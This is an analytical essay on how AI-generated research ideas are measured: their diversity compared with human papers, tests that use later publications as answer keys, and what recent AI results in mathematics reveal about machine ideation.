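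Some evidence suggests that variety helps AI agents get results. *Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026) tests agents on quantitative finance, where they work over several rounds to propose and test formulas for predicting returns. Across 28 runs, final scores tended to be lower when the ideas within a round were more alike (rank correlation of −0.43). But the benchmark only accepts formulas that aren't too closely correlated with one another, so it partly rewards variety by design.

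### 4,000 ideas, about 200 of them distinct

To find repeats among the Stanford agent's 4,000 short ideas on each topic, Si and colleagues used a small language model to turn each idea into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then calculated the cosine similarity between pairs of embeddings:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and dividing by the bottom removes the effect of their lengths. The similarity is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, the lists (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.8. Si and colleagues chose 0.8 as their threshold after looking at pairs of ideas by hand, and counted an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea on the topic was above 0.8.

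Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas passed. The agent was given the titles of its earlier ideas and told not to repeat them, but the share of new ideas still fell from batch to batch, and the total number of distinct ideas levelled off.

This is a problem for the strategy of generating many ideas and keeping the best. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 4,000 independent ideas should be about 3.6 standard deviations above the average, compared with about 2.7 for the best of 200. The chance of at least one idea 3 standard deviations above the average is over 99% with 4,000 ideas and 24% with 200. The true loss is probably smaller, because near-duplicates can differ in quality and a second version may fix a flaw in the first. But once the number of distinct ideas has levelled off, generating another thousand helps very little, however good the ranker is.

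The figure of 200 depends on the threshold and on how well embeddings capture meaning. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) gives two examples of embeddings misjudging similarity. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had a similarity of only 0.37, while a model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71. The Stanford ideas all came from one model and followed one format, so their wording may have made them look more alike than they were.

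Si and colleagues also had no human ideas to compare on this measure, because nobody writes 4,000 ideas on one topic. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, applied the same threshold to 24 research directions that a model had written for 24 researchers, and found 22 distinct groups. This result is hard to compare with Si and colleagues' 5%, because the researchers worked in three different areas and repeats are much rarer among 24 ideas than among 4,000.

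### Different ideas of the same kind

Ideas that pass a check for duplicates can also still follow the same pattern. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, by Ziyu Chen, Yilun Zhao and Arman Cohan, looks for such patterns using 11,683 published papers, about half from machine-learning conferences and half from the journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, a language model extracted the main idea and identified several earlier works that had probably led to it. Nine other models then read the titles and abstracts of those earlier works and proposed one idea each.

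Chen, Zhao and Cohan sorted every idea in two ways, with seven categories for each:

- Why the study is needed: a contradiction, a missing explanation, assumptions that are too narrow, missing evidence, disconnected lines of work, a risk of failure, or a shortage of resources.
- What the study contributes: a synthesis, a wider scope, greater robustness, a formal theory, a set of measurements, a working system, or a better way of searching or optimising.

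Chain-of-verification would probably be labeled as responding to a risk of failure and contributing greater robustness. GPT-5.4-mini assigned the labels, and on a sample of 150 papers its labels closely matched those of two of the researchers (average kappas of 0.84 and 0.81 for the two sets of categories).

A need to connect separate lines of work motivated 12.1% of the human ideas and, depending on the model, 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas. Synthesis was the main contribution of 5.1% of the human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the models' ideas. Chen, Zhao and Cohan also summarised the human ideas and those of two of the models in one sentence each. The main verb was "integrate" in 34.2% of the summaries of the models' ideas and 2.35% of those of the human ideas, while "replace" was more common for the human ideas (9.13% against 0.92%).

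To measure variety across all the categories at once, they used normalised entropy. If a source has n categories and produces a share p of its ideas in each, then:

H = −(sum of p × log₂ p) / log₂ n

Suppose there are four categories and a source puts half of its ideas in one, a quarter in another and an eighth in each of the other two. The logarithms of these shares are −1, −2, −3 and −3, so:

H = (½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3) / 2 = 1.75 / 2 = 0.875

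The 1.75 is the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify an idea's category, and the 2 is the number needed if all four categories were equally common. A source that used all four equally would score 1, and one that used a single category would score 0.

Entropy is easier to picture as the number of equally common categories that would produce it, which is n to the power H. The table gives this number for the reasons behind the studies.

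| Source | Entropy of reasons | Equivalent number of reasons, out of 7 | Entropy of contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 0.926 | 6.1 | 0.920 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.758 | 4.4 | 0.874 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.737 | 4.2 | 0.879 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.568 | 3.0 | 0.814 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.550 | 2.9 | 0.735 |

All nine models had lower entropy than the human papers on both measures. Scoring ideas one at a time would not reveal this. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas were rated slightly more specific than the human ones and less generic, but they covered a narrower range of reasons.

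Entropy depends only on how ideas are distributed across the categories, so a system that had one idea in each of the seven categories and kept repeating them would get a perfect score. A full account of variety therefore also needs a check for duplicates.

The task may also have pushed the models towards synthesis, because it gave them a handful of related abstracts and asked them to "synthesize" the research gap. With more neutral wording, the share of bridging ideas fell from 49.7% to 44.9% for Qwen3-8B but rose from 52.2% to 54.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so that word wasn't the main cause. The new instructions still asked for one coherent idea based on the whole set of papers, though. The human authors never worked from such a set, because the model put it together afterwards.

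More information and more reasoning didn't help. Both models produced more bridging ideas when given summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts, and letting Qwen3-8B reason before answering raised its share of bridging ideas to 71.1%.

### Staying close to the starting papers

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, measured variety within 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer to offshore wind power. They combined five methods of generating ideas with five language models. The methods included a version of *The AI Scientist*'s ideation stage and a single plain prompt. Each run started from five related papers, and every method except the plain prompt could search for more papers. The runs produced 219,655 usable ideas.

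The distances below are 1 minus the cosine similarity. In the first row, the human papers come from the same areas as the AI ideas. In the other rows, they are later papers that cited at least one of the five starting papers.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Average distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
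| Share of the field's most common keywords in the following year | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Estimated citation impact | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The first row is the most direct measure of variety. The AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out than the human papers, and the gap appeared in all 12 fields except mathematics. Mixing systems helped only a little, since the average distance between ideas from different language models was 0.570, still below the human figure.

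The gap in the second row is larger but harder to interpret, because a paper can cite an earlier one in passing and be about something else, but the agents had to build on all five papers. The last two rows aren't really about variety. An agent that explored neglected topics would cover fewer of the next year's popular keywords. The impact estimate relies on the citations of similar papers, which predict a paper's own citations only weakly (a correlation of 0.155).

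Tang and Yang also found that only 10.5% of the AI ideas asked a research question absent from the starting papers, while 90.4% used a new method. This suggests that the agents rarely find new problems. But there is no matching figure for human papers, many of which also apply new methods to old questions.

Four of the five models were fairly small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters. The fifth, GPT-5.4, contributed only 2,400 of the 232,800 runs. Its ideas were less varied than any smaller model's, so the gap doesn't seem to come from using weak models.

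### One model against thousands of people

These comparisons set each model's ideas against papers by thousands of people with different training and interests. A single researcher's ideas would also look narrow next to those of a whole field.

Deng and colleagues separated variety within a list of ideas from variety across lists in an experiment on fitness products. They asked 99 people for ten ideas each, and ran 99 independent sessions of GPT-4o with the same request. They sorted the ideas by type of exercise, psychological need and form of product, which gave 810 possible combinations. The people's ideas covered 208 combinations and the model's covered 89. But within a single list of ten, people and the model moved into new categories at almost exactly the same rate. The model's sessions were less varied as a group because they tended to begin with ideas from the same categories.

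So the objection is right about individual ability, at least for fitness products, where one session's ideas were about as varied as one person's. It is weaker when applied to a whole field. If thousands of researchers ask the same model for ideas, the model's ideas replace those of thousands of people, so they should be compared with the ideas of a population. Newer models may produce less variety across sessions. The first ideas from ten sessions covered an average of 8.7 categories with GPT-4o and 4.2 with GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 14.3 for ten people.

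### Changing the prompt

Variety also depends on how people use a model. When Deng and colleagues told the model to answer as a different ordinary person in each session, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, it covered 208 combinations, the same as the human group. They then had it draft ten short titles, make them bolder and more distinct, and expand them. With 83 participants on each side, the model covered 240 combinations and the people covered 196. A similar procedure didn't help people. Raising the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, didn't close the gap.

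This is strong evidence that a model can produce more varied ideas than it does by default. But the human participants were recruited online and were not product designers. Deng and colleagues also didn't measure whether the ideas were good, and it is easier to produce varied ideas if they don't have to be.

Other attempts to increase variety had mixed results. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), which also studied product ideas, found that giving a model problems that people had chosen made its ideas more varied, but repeatedly asking it for bolder ideas made them less varied. Many of the bolder ideas were for scented products. People working without AI still had the most varied ideas. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that some prompts made individual ideas more unusual, but ideas from different models remained similar.

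The remedies have made AI research ideas more varied, but not clearly as varied as those of a human field. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) had models look for analogies in other fields, which reduced repetition. Zhong and colleagues found that assigning topics made proposals much more varied, though still less varied than human papers. Training can increase or reduce variety. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) raised an 8-billion-parameter model's coverage of research paradigms from 0.738 to 0.943 on a scale up to 1. Reinforcement learning on experimental results, however, left another model repeating two simple ideas.

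### People crowd together too

Human researchers also follow fashions and compete over the same problems. The human figures already include any crowding this causes, so it doesn't explain the gap between people and models. The entropy of the reasons in the human papers was 0.822 for *Nature Communications* and 0.952 for machine learning, and the models had lower entropy in both groups.

A more serious problem is that published papers understate how much researchers' ideas overlap. When two teams have the same idea, the slower one often changes or abandons its project, and reviewers tend to reject papers that repeat published work. The AI ideas were not filtered in this way. A fairer comparison would use ideas that researchers had before they knew what their rivals were doing. The fitness experiment did this for product ideas and still found a large gap when the AI was given the default prompt.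 But neither of the two large studies of research ideas included unpublished human ideas.

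## Using later human discoveries as the answer key

Published papers are an imperfect record of the ideas researchers have, but they show which ideas researchers pursued. Some tests use them as an answer key. Testers give a system only what people knew before a certain date, ask it for research ideas, and compare those ideas with the papers published afterward. This standard doesn't depend on a few experts' preferences, and nobody has to carry out the ideas to evaluate them.

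### General relativity from old books

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known test of this kind. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, a conversation between Hassabis and Manyika (2026), he suggests training an AI system on knowledge up to 1910 and seeing whether it can come up with general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. He wants to know whether AI can make "true intuitive leaps of discovery" and says, "For now, the answer is clearly no", which is his opinion rather than an experimental result.

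In February 2026 he put the cutoff at 1911, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?") (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026). By the end of 1911, Einstein had published special relativity (1905), proposed that gravity is locally indistinguishable from acceleration (1907), and used that idea to predict that gravity bends light (1911). A model with a library from the end of 1911 would start with all of these steps, while a model with a library from 1899 would have to find them itself.

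Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried the harder version by training a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. He wanted to see whether it could come up with quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. He gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the thought experiment of a person in a lift, which helped Einstein develop general relativity. Zhang reports that the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it mostly failed, imitating the language of old physics without connecting the phenomena.

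These failures are weak evidence about AI in general, because models trained on old text are small and the text is poor. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists Hla's model at 3.29 billion parameters. A larger one, talkie, has 13 billion and learned from English text published before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) explain that ordinary scanning software garbles old books. With the same compute, models trained on the scanned text reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. A model like this could easily fail to find general relativity because it can't do the mathematics, even if it could make the intuitive leaps.

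A success would also be hard to interpret, because later knowledge leaks into the training text. Libraries misdate some documents, and old books often have modern introductions or footnotes. Newer transcription software sometimes inserts modern facts. Despite a filter for anachronisms, talkie contains information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the founding of the United Nations. Levine and colleagues used Claude models to teach it to hold a conversation, which could also have introduced modern ideas.

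Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, argues that language models can't pass such a test however large they are:

1. Einstein had too little data to infer the axioms of general relativity as a pattern.
2. He couldn't deduce them, because axioms are what deductions start from.
3. So he needed abduction, the invention of new explanations.
4. Language models have no mechanism for abduction.
5. So a language model couldn't have found the axioms.

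Premise 4 is the doubtful one. Language models propose explanations all the time, and even Hla's small model once came close to proposing light quanta. Most of its explanations were bad, but that doesn't show that better models can't produce good ones.

Testers can avoid old books altogether. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests artificial worlds with hidden laws, which no model can have read about. Zhang describes one such test, in which Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model produced a different wrong law for each system. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues instead rewrite known discoveries as puzzles without the field's vocabulary, so that a modern model can't simply recall the answer. But whoever writes the puzzle knows the solution and may give some of it away.

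### A recent cutoff

IdeaTaste, a test by Zhong and colleagues, used the literature available at the end of 2025 in four fields: machine-learning systems, code generation, world models (which learn to predict how an environment changes) and automated research. Agents running on six modern language models searched this literature and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The answer key was 11,566 papers from January to August 2026.

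One measure compares the works that the proposals and papers cite. If a paper cites 20 earlier works, a proposal cites 10, and they share 5, their similarity is 5 out of the 25 different works, or 0.2. The score uses each proposal's similarity to its closest paper and each paper's similarity to its closest proposal.

The other measure compares ideas. A language model summarises each document in five parts: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model then checks which parts of a human paper also appear in the most similar proposals. Rare matches count for more:

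weight of a part = −log₂(share of human papers that match another human paper on that part)

Among human papers on machine-learning systems, 28.3% share a problem with another human paper, but only 4.0% share an approach. Matching a problem therefore has a weight of about 1.8, and matching an approach has a weight of about 4.6, two and a half times as much.

The human level is how well the 2026 papers score against one another. On average, the AI proposals reached 26% of that level on citations and 18% on ideas. The human level is low because researchers mostly work on different things. The human papers covered 10.5% to 13.9% of one another's ideas, depending on the field, so the AI proposals covered only about 2% of the papers' ideas.

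The table shows the share of human papers in machine-learning systems that were matched on each part. The AI figures are for agents that received a research topic.

| Part of the idea | Other human papers | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 28.3% | 10.0% | 1.8% |
| Motivation | 42.6% | 20.3% | 3.0% |
| Approach | 4.0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Research plan | 7.2% | 0.9% | 0.04% |

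Both models matched problems far more often than approaches. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is turning a problem into a concrete approach. But human papers also share problems more often than approaches, because an approach is more specific. Relative to the human level, DeepSeek's proposals fell further behind on approaches than on problems. Across the four fields, Llama's stayed at roughly a third of the human level on every part, so the conclusion fits DeepSeek better than Llama.

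For one of the human papers, one AI proposal matched and another was a near miss. The paper concerns language models that consist of many "experts", with a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them. Fetching experts that aren't in fast memory takes time, so the paper's method trains the router to prefer recently used ones. The matching proposal did much the same. The other proposed leaving the model unchanged and predicting which experts it would need, so that they could be fetched early. It matched on problem and motivation but not on approach, although it might work just as well.

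The comparison also favours the human papers in some ways. A paper from August 2026 could draw on papers and models released that spring, while the agents could search and cite only literature from 2025 or earlier. The human papers also far outnumbered the 300 proposals in a typical set, which gave each human paper more chances of a match. Zhong and colleagues tested the effect of size by making some sets up to 17 times larger. The scores rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level.

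All six models were weaker than the strongest of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, and several were small, cheap versions. A stronger model might do better, but the results don't clearly suggest that it would. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six, matched the most human ideas but received the lowest ratings from human reviewers.

### What the reviewers thought

In a blind review, eleven people scored 96 of the proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers. These are the averages on a scale from 0 to 100:

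| Score | 2026 papers | AI proposals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.2 | 4.3 |
| Contribution | 54.0 | 45.3 | 8.7 |
| Soundness | 49.8 | 38.5 | 11.3 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 63.8 | 11.6 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 50.4 | 20.3 |
| Overall | 49.5 | 38.5 | 10.9 |

The AI proposals did worst on expected success. In the 2024 Stanford study, by contrast, reviewers expected AI ideas to work about as well as human ones. But the human ideas in that study were new proposals, while the 2026 papers described methods that researchers had already tried and probably improved.

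The blinding also worked poorly. Reviewers labelled the work as AI-made in 86% of reviews of AI proposals and 39% of reviews of human papers, so anyone who distrusts AI ideas could have marked them down. General prejudice would probably have lowered every score, so it doesn't easily explain why the difference was five times as large for expected success as for presentation. But if reviewers expected AI to write well and have impractical ideas, that could have produced this pattern.

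DeepSeek's proposals scored 46.9 overall, nearly as high as the human papers, although they matched very few human ideas. That score is uncertain because there were only 16 proposals per model. Still, together with Llama's result, it suggests that agreement with later papers can be a poor guide to quality. Zhong and colleagues likewise treat matching as a measure of whether a model anticipates researchers' choices, not of whether its ideas are good.

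### Scoring ideas by later citations

Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, tries to measure quality by giving more credit for matching an influential paper. The test sets a cutoff of June 2023 and compares each AI idea with 27,589 AI papers from the following 30 months. An idea matches a paper if their embeddings are similar enough, and each paper has an impact score:

impact = 0.6 × citations (scaled from 0 to 1) + 0.4 if a top conference published it

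Each idea gets the score of its highest-impact match, or 0 if it matches nothing. Jiang compared 100 ideas from a system that read earlier papers with 100 from the same model given only a topic name. The system that read papers averaged 0.297, and the model given only a topic name averaged 0.119. An LLM judge scored the two almost the same (7.44 and 7.40 out of 10).

Citations seem to affect the score less than one might expect, because a few papers have so many that almost all the others are close to 0 on the scaled measure. The median score for the system that read papers was 0.403, nearly all of which must be the 0.4 given for a top conference. For a typical idea, then, the test measures little more than whether a top conference accepted a paper on a similar subject. The matches are also loose. That system's ideas matched nine papers each on average, and an idea specific enough to anticipate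 a particular discovery shouldn't match that many papers.

Among the ideas from the system that read papers, those the LLM judge rated more novel tended to score lower (correlation −0.29). Jiang infers that LLM judges overvalue ideas that sound novel but aren't. Some of the examples fit this explanation, such as a broad game-theoretic framework for alignment that the judge gave 8 out of 10 and that matched no later paper. But a truly unusual idea will also resemble fewer later papers, so a good judge of novelty could produce the same correlation.

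### Reconstructing one paper at a time

A stricter test is whether an AI system can come up with the idea of one particular paper. Si, Chu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the Stanford one, tested this in *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, using 152 papers that the ICLR 2026 conference had selected for talks. For each paper, they gave Claude Code, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a summary of works the paper cited and a broad direction such as "Agent Safety". They then scored its ideas on a list of questions about the human idea, giving 1 point for a yes, half a point for a partial match and 0 for a no.

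The best idea for each paper averaged 0.29, and all the ideas averaged 0.15. Even among the best ideas, only 12% of the questions about the method were answered yes, compared with 42% of those about the problem. In separate tasks, the agent scored 0.36 when it planned experiments for the human idea and 0.65 when it wrote up the human results. The writing score is higher partly because the agent already had the idea, plan and findings.

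A language model answered the checklist questions. On 20 examples, its scores correlated at 0.70 with human ratings of how well the agent had reconstructed the original, which is reasonable support for the method. The agent's ideas may still be good despite their low scores, since several good papers could follow from the same reading list. However, 78.4% of its ideas mainly combined elements of the papers it had received. When the researchers checked 20 cases by hand, they found this pattern in 17 of the agent's ideas and none of the human ones.

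### The co-scientist and the stolen tails

An unpublished discovery makes a better answer key, because a model can't have read it. In 2025, Google reported such a test of its AI co-scientist, a group of agents that proposes and ranks hypotheses. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London had been studying cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria. A cf-PICI makes its own protein shell but needs a tail from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, to enter a new cell. The team asked the co-scientist how the same cf-PICIs ended up in many bacterial species.

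The co-scientist returned several hypotheses after two days. Its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs can infect a wider range of bacteria by interacting with the tails of different phages. The Imperial team had already confirmed this in experiments but had not published it.

The dispute is about how much of the answer was already in print. The same team had published a paper in 2023 showing that cf-PICIs take phage tails to spread, and the co-scientist had access to it. Penadés told *New Scientist* that all the pieces had been published, although separately. When the researchers wrote the 2023 paper, they assumed that a cf-PICI could take tails only from a phage infecting the same cell. The remaining step was to drop that assumption. The co-scientist may have identified the assumption and rejected it, or its reasoning may never have included it.

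Either way, the system found a correct hypothesis that specialists had taken a long time to reach, which is decent evidence that it can have useful ideas. The team's ten years, which news reports contrasted with the system's two days, included finding cf-PICIs, working out what to ask and doing the experiments. This is also a single case that Google chose to publicise, and nobody outside the company knows how many similar attempts failed.

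### Memory and hints

Most answer keys are public, so testers have to make sure the model hasn't seen them. In *HindSight*, the literature cutoff was June 2023, but the model's knowledge ran until December 2023. Jiang describes these six months as a safety margin, but they actually create a risk of leakage, because the model may have learned about papers from the first six months of the answer key. Jiang's main example of a successful idea matched IP-Adapter, a method for controlling image generators that appeared in August 2023. Both systems used the same model, so leakage doesn't obviously explain the difference between them, but it's hard to say that either one anticipated anything when the model may already have seen the answers.

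IdeaTaste has a better check for leakage. Two of the six models it tested finished training before 2026 and can't have seen the answers, while the other four might have. The two older models reached 26% of the human level on ideas, and the newer ones reached 14%. Leakage could still have helped the newer models a little, since the groups differ in other ways, but it evidently didn't make them good at the test.

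Removing hints from such a test is harder than removing the agent's memory of the answers. Si, Chu and colleagues described each paper's research direction at four levels of detail, none of which revealed the problem or method, and the agent's score rose with each level. The reading list was also a hint, because it came from the paper the agent was supposed to reconstruct, and choosing what to read is part of having the idea. In IdeaTaste, by contrast, telling agents more about their field barely changed how many human ideas they matched, probably because this information came from the older literature and not from the answers.

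The relativity test has the same problem. Hassabis also says that "Asking the right question is the hardest part of science", yet anyone who asks a model for a new theory of gravity has already chosen the question. In 1911, few physicists thought a new theory of gravity was needed. Hla went further by also supplying Einstein's lift thought experiment. A stricter version would give the model the old texts and ask only what is worth working on, but then a model that proposed excellent research on another subject would fail.

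### Good ideas that nobody pursued

An answer key made from later research contains only the ideas people chose to pursue. Jiang accepts that *HindSight* may therefore undervalue revolutionary ideas, and that an idea with a score of 0 isn't necessarily bad. In the gene-transfer case, Penadés said that the co-scientist's other hypotheses also made sense, and that his team had started work on one that they had never considered. A test that checked only for the known answer would have given that hypothesis no credit.

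Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift shows how badly this could go wrong. Suppose a system had read all of geology up to the end of 1911 and proposed that the continents were once joined and had moved apart. Over the next 30 months, its idea would have matched Wegener's own publications and little else. Most geologists explained the similar fossils on separate continents by land bridges that had since sunk. A system that proposed one more land bridge would have scored higher because it matched more papers, even though its idea was worse.

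Continental drift would have scored much better against an answer key from the 1960s, though not perfectly, because Wegener thought that continents push through the ocean floor, whereas in the modern theory they are carried along on moving plates. But waiting fifty years isn't practical for testing today's ideas, and moving the cutoff back fifty years would again mean training a model on old text.

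Zhong and colleagues partly tested whether AI proposals that match no human paper are often overlooked opportunities, in which case reviewers should rate them at least as highly as matched proposals. Reviewers gave the unmatched proposals 46.6 for expected success, compared with 54.2 for the matched ones. Human papers without an AI counterpart scored slightly higher than those with one (72.4 against 69.0), so reviewers weren't just marking down anything unusual. The unmatched proposals also scored lower on feasibility, but their overall rating was almost the same (37.9 against 39.2).

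This is reasonable evidence that the average unmatched proposal isn't a neglected breakthrough. It is much weaker evidence about rare exceptions, because reviewers saw only 48 unmatched proposals. If one in a hundred were outstanding, there would be a 62% chance that the sample contained none. Reviewers might also have failed to recognise an outstanding proposal, because expected success is a forecast by experts in the field. In 1912, most geologists would have given continental drift a low score for expected success.

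## What AI discoveries in mathematics and science show

Expert forecasts matter less in mathematics, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on what anyone expected. In 2026, AI systems settled several famous open problems. How much each result shows about ideation depends on who chose the question, who had the key idea, who selected the result and how people checked it. Lean, which appears in the table, is a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

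| Result in 2026 | Who chose the question | Source of the key idea | Who selected the result | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture is false (May) | Paul Erdős posed it, and OpenAI gave it to a model | The model | OpenAI | Mathematicians read the proof |
| Jacobian conjecture is false (July) | Akhil Mathew suggested it | Claude Fable, used by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic | Alpöge | Direct calculation, then proof checkers |
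| Unique Games Conjecture is true (October) | Subhash Khot posed it, and OpenAI gave it to a model | The model | OpenAI | Lean |
| Riemann hypothesis is true (November) | Alpöge | Alpöge for the direction, Claude for much of the construction | Alpöge | Lean and independent proof checkers |

### The unit distance construction

The unit distance problem is to find the largest possible number of pairs among n points in the plane that are one unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of 1, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1, which makes about 2n pairs. A better method is to use a length that occurs in many directions. For example, each point far enough from the edge has 12 others at distance 5. Four are along its row and column, and eight are reached by steps such as (3, 4), since 3² + 4² = 5². Shrinking the grid by a factor of 5 turns these into unit distances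 and gives about 6n pairs. With a length of 65 instead of 5, each point far enough from the edge has 36 others at that distance.

This can continue forever, but the useful lengths grow quickly and need ever larger grids, so the number of partners per point grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, such as n^0.01. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement could do fundamentally better. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), OpenAI's model proved that for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances.

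The new idea was to replace the grid with something from another branch of mathematics. A grid point (a, b) can stand for the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The number 5 then factors into (2 + i)(2 − i), and squaring the first factor gives 3 + 4i, which is the step (3, 4). More factors give more directions. Number theorists study larger number systems, with many dimensions, in which ordinary primes split into many more factors. The construction goes roughly as follows:

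1. Choose a number system with d dimensions in which some small primes split into as many factors as possible.
2. Combine the factors to make many numbers of length exactly 1, which serve as steps.
3. Take a large set of points in this system that many of the steps connect.
4. Project the points onto the ordinary plane in a way that keeps the length of each step equal to 1.

Suppose that the number of points is Cᵈ and that each point has about cᵈ partners, for fixed numbers c and C. Then:

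partners per point = n^(log c / log C)

If c were 2 and C were 100, the exponent would be about 0.15, however large d became. The hard part is finding suitable number systems of ever higher dimension while C stays fixed, and number theorists already had the tools for this. The real exponent is much smaller than in this example. Summarised Essays' *An OpenAI Model Has Disproved a Central Conjecture in Discrete Geometry* (2026) reports that Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, showed that ε can be 0.014. At that value, the construction is guaranteed to beat the grid only for astronomically large n.

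Experts disagree more about how creative the proof is than about the proof itself. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming" (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*). The proof uses known tools, though their use on this problem appears to be new. The idea looks combinational in Boden's terms. Several experts thought a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been richer than a counterexample.

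The newsletter Natural20 suggests that human taste was part of the obstacle, because many mathematicians believed Erdős and so had little reason to look for a counterexample. If so, the model may have succeeded partly by trying something that experts could have done but thought unpromising. The result would then be weaker evidence of exceptional technical ability, but the idea is still original and correct.

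### Finding one object

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition and multiplication. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is never zero, the map can be undone near any point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the entire map. A polynomial map is a counterexample if its determinant is a non-zero constant and it sends two different points to the same place.

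Checking a proposed counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is routine algebra, and people had verified the AI's by the next morning, according to Fortune (2026). The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), also notes that it is quick to verify, and argues that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, thinks the AI combined learned intuition with extensive computer search.

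The human contribution is harder to establish. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that the announcement credited Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. These credits don't show how much Alpöge steered the search.

The counterexample also came without an explanation. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen found simple properties that explain which terms appear in the map, but not the numbers that multiply them. Mathematicians can therefore be sure that the answer is right while knowing little about the idea behind it.

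A new result doesn't always need a new idea. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2x + 1, and its rank measures how plentiful its rational solutions are. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record from a rank of at least 29 to at least 32. But Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that the searches used a technique Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. The records are therefore good evidence that AI can help carry out a known method, but weak evidence that it can come up with new research ideas.

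### A new code for Unique Games

In August 2026, Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, pointed out that many of the best-known AI results were counterexamples. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* explains that a counterexample needs only one object, so a searcher can keep guessing until one works. Gowers agreed that language models could also prove difficult statements. In a passage quoted on Hacker News (2026), he suggested that a better sign of human-level ability would be proofs whose methods are surprising at first but seem natural in hindsight.

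The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture two months later met at least half of that standard. The conjecture is about colouring the points of a network, where each line between two points carries a rule that the colour at one end fixes the colour at the other. It is easy to find out whether all the rules can hold at once by trying each colour for one point and following the rules from there. Khot conjectured in 2002 that the problem becomes much harder when a few rules have to fail. With enough colours, he proposed, even telling networks where 99% of the rules can hold from networks where only 1% can is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

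Proofs of this kind rely on codes, which write out a possible solution with so much repetition that a few random checks reveal whether it is any good. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the first impressions sent to him by his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for much of her career. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". The code differed from the two she compared it with, the long code and the short code, and its construction was recursive.

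This seems more original than the unit distance construction, because its central component appears to be new. None of the 540 model submissions in TasteVal reached that level. But Moshkovitz was writing the evening after the release and found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help, so someone may still trace part of the code to earlier work. She also suspected that a proof using a more natural code might exist, so it is too early to tell whether this one will seem natural in hindsight.

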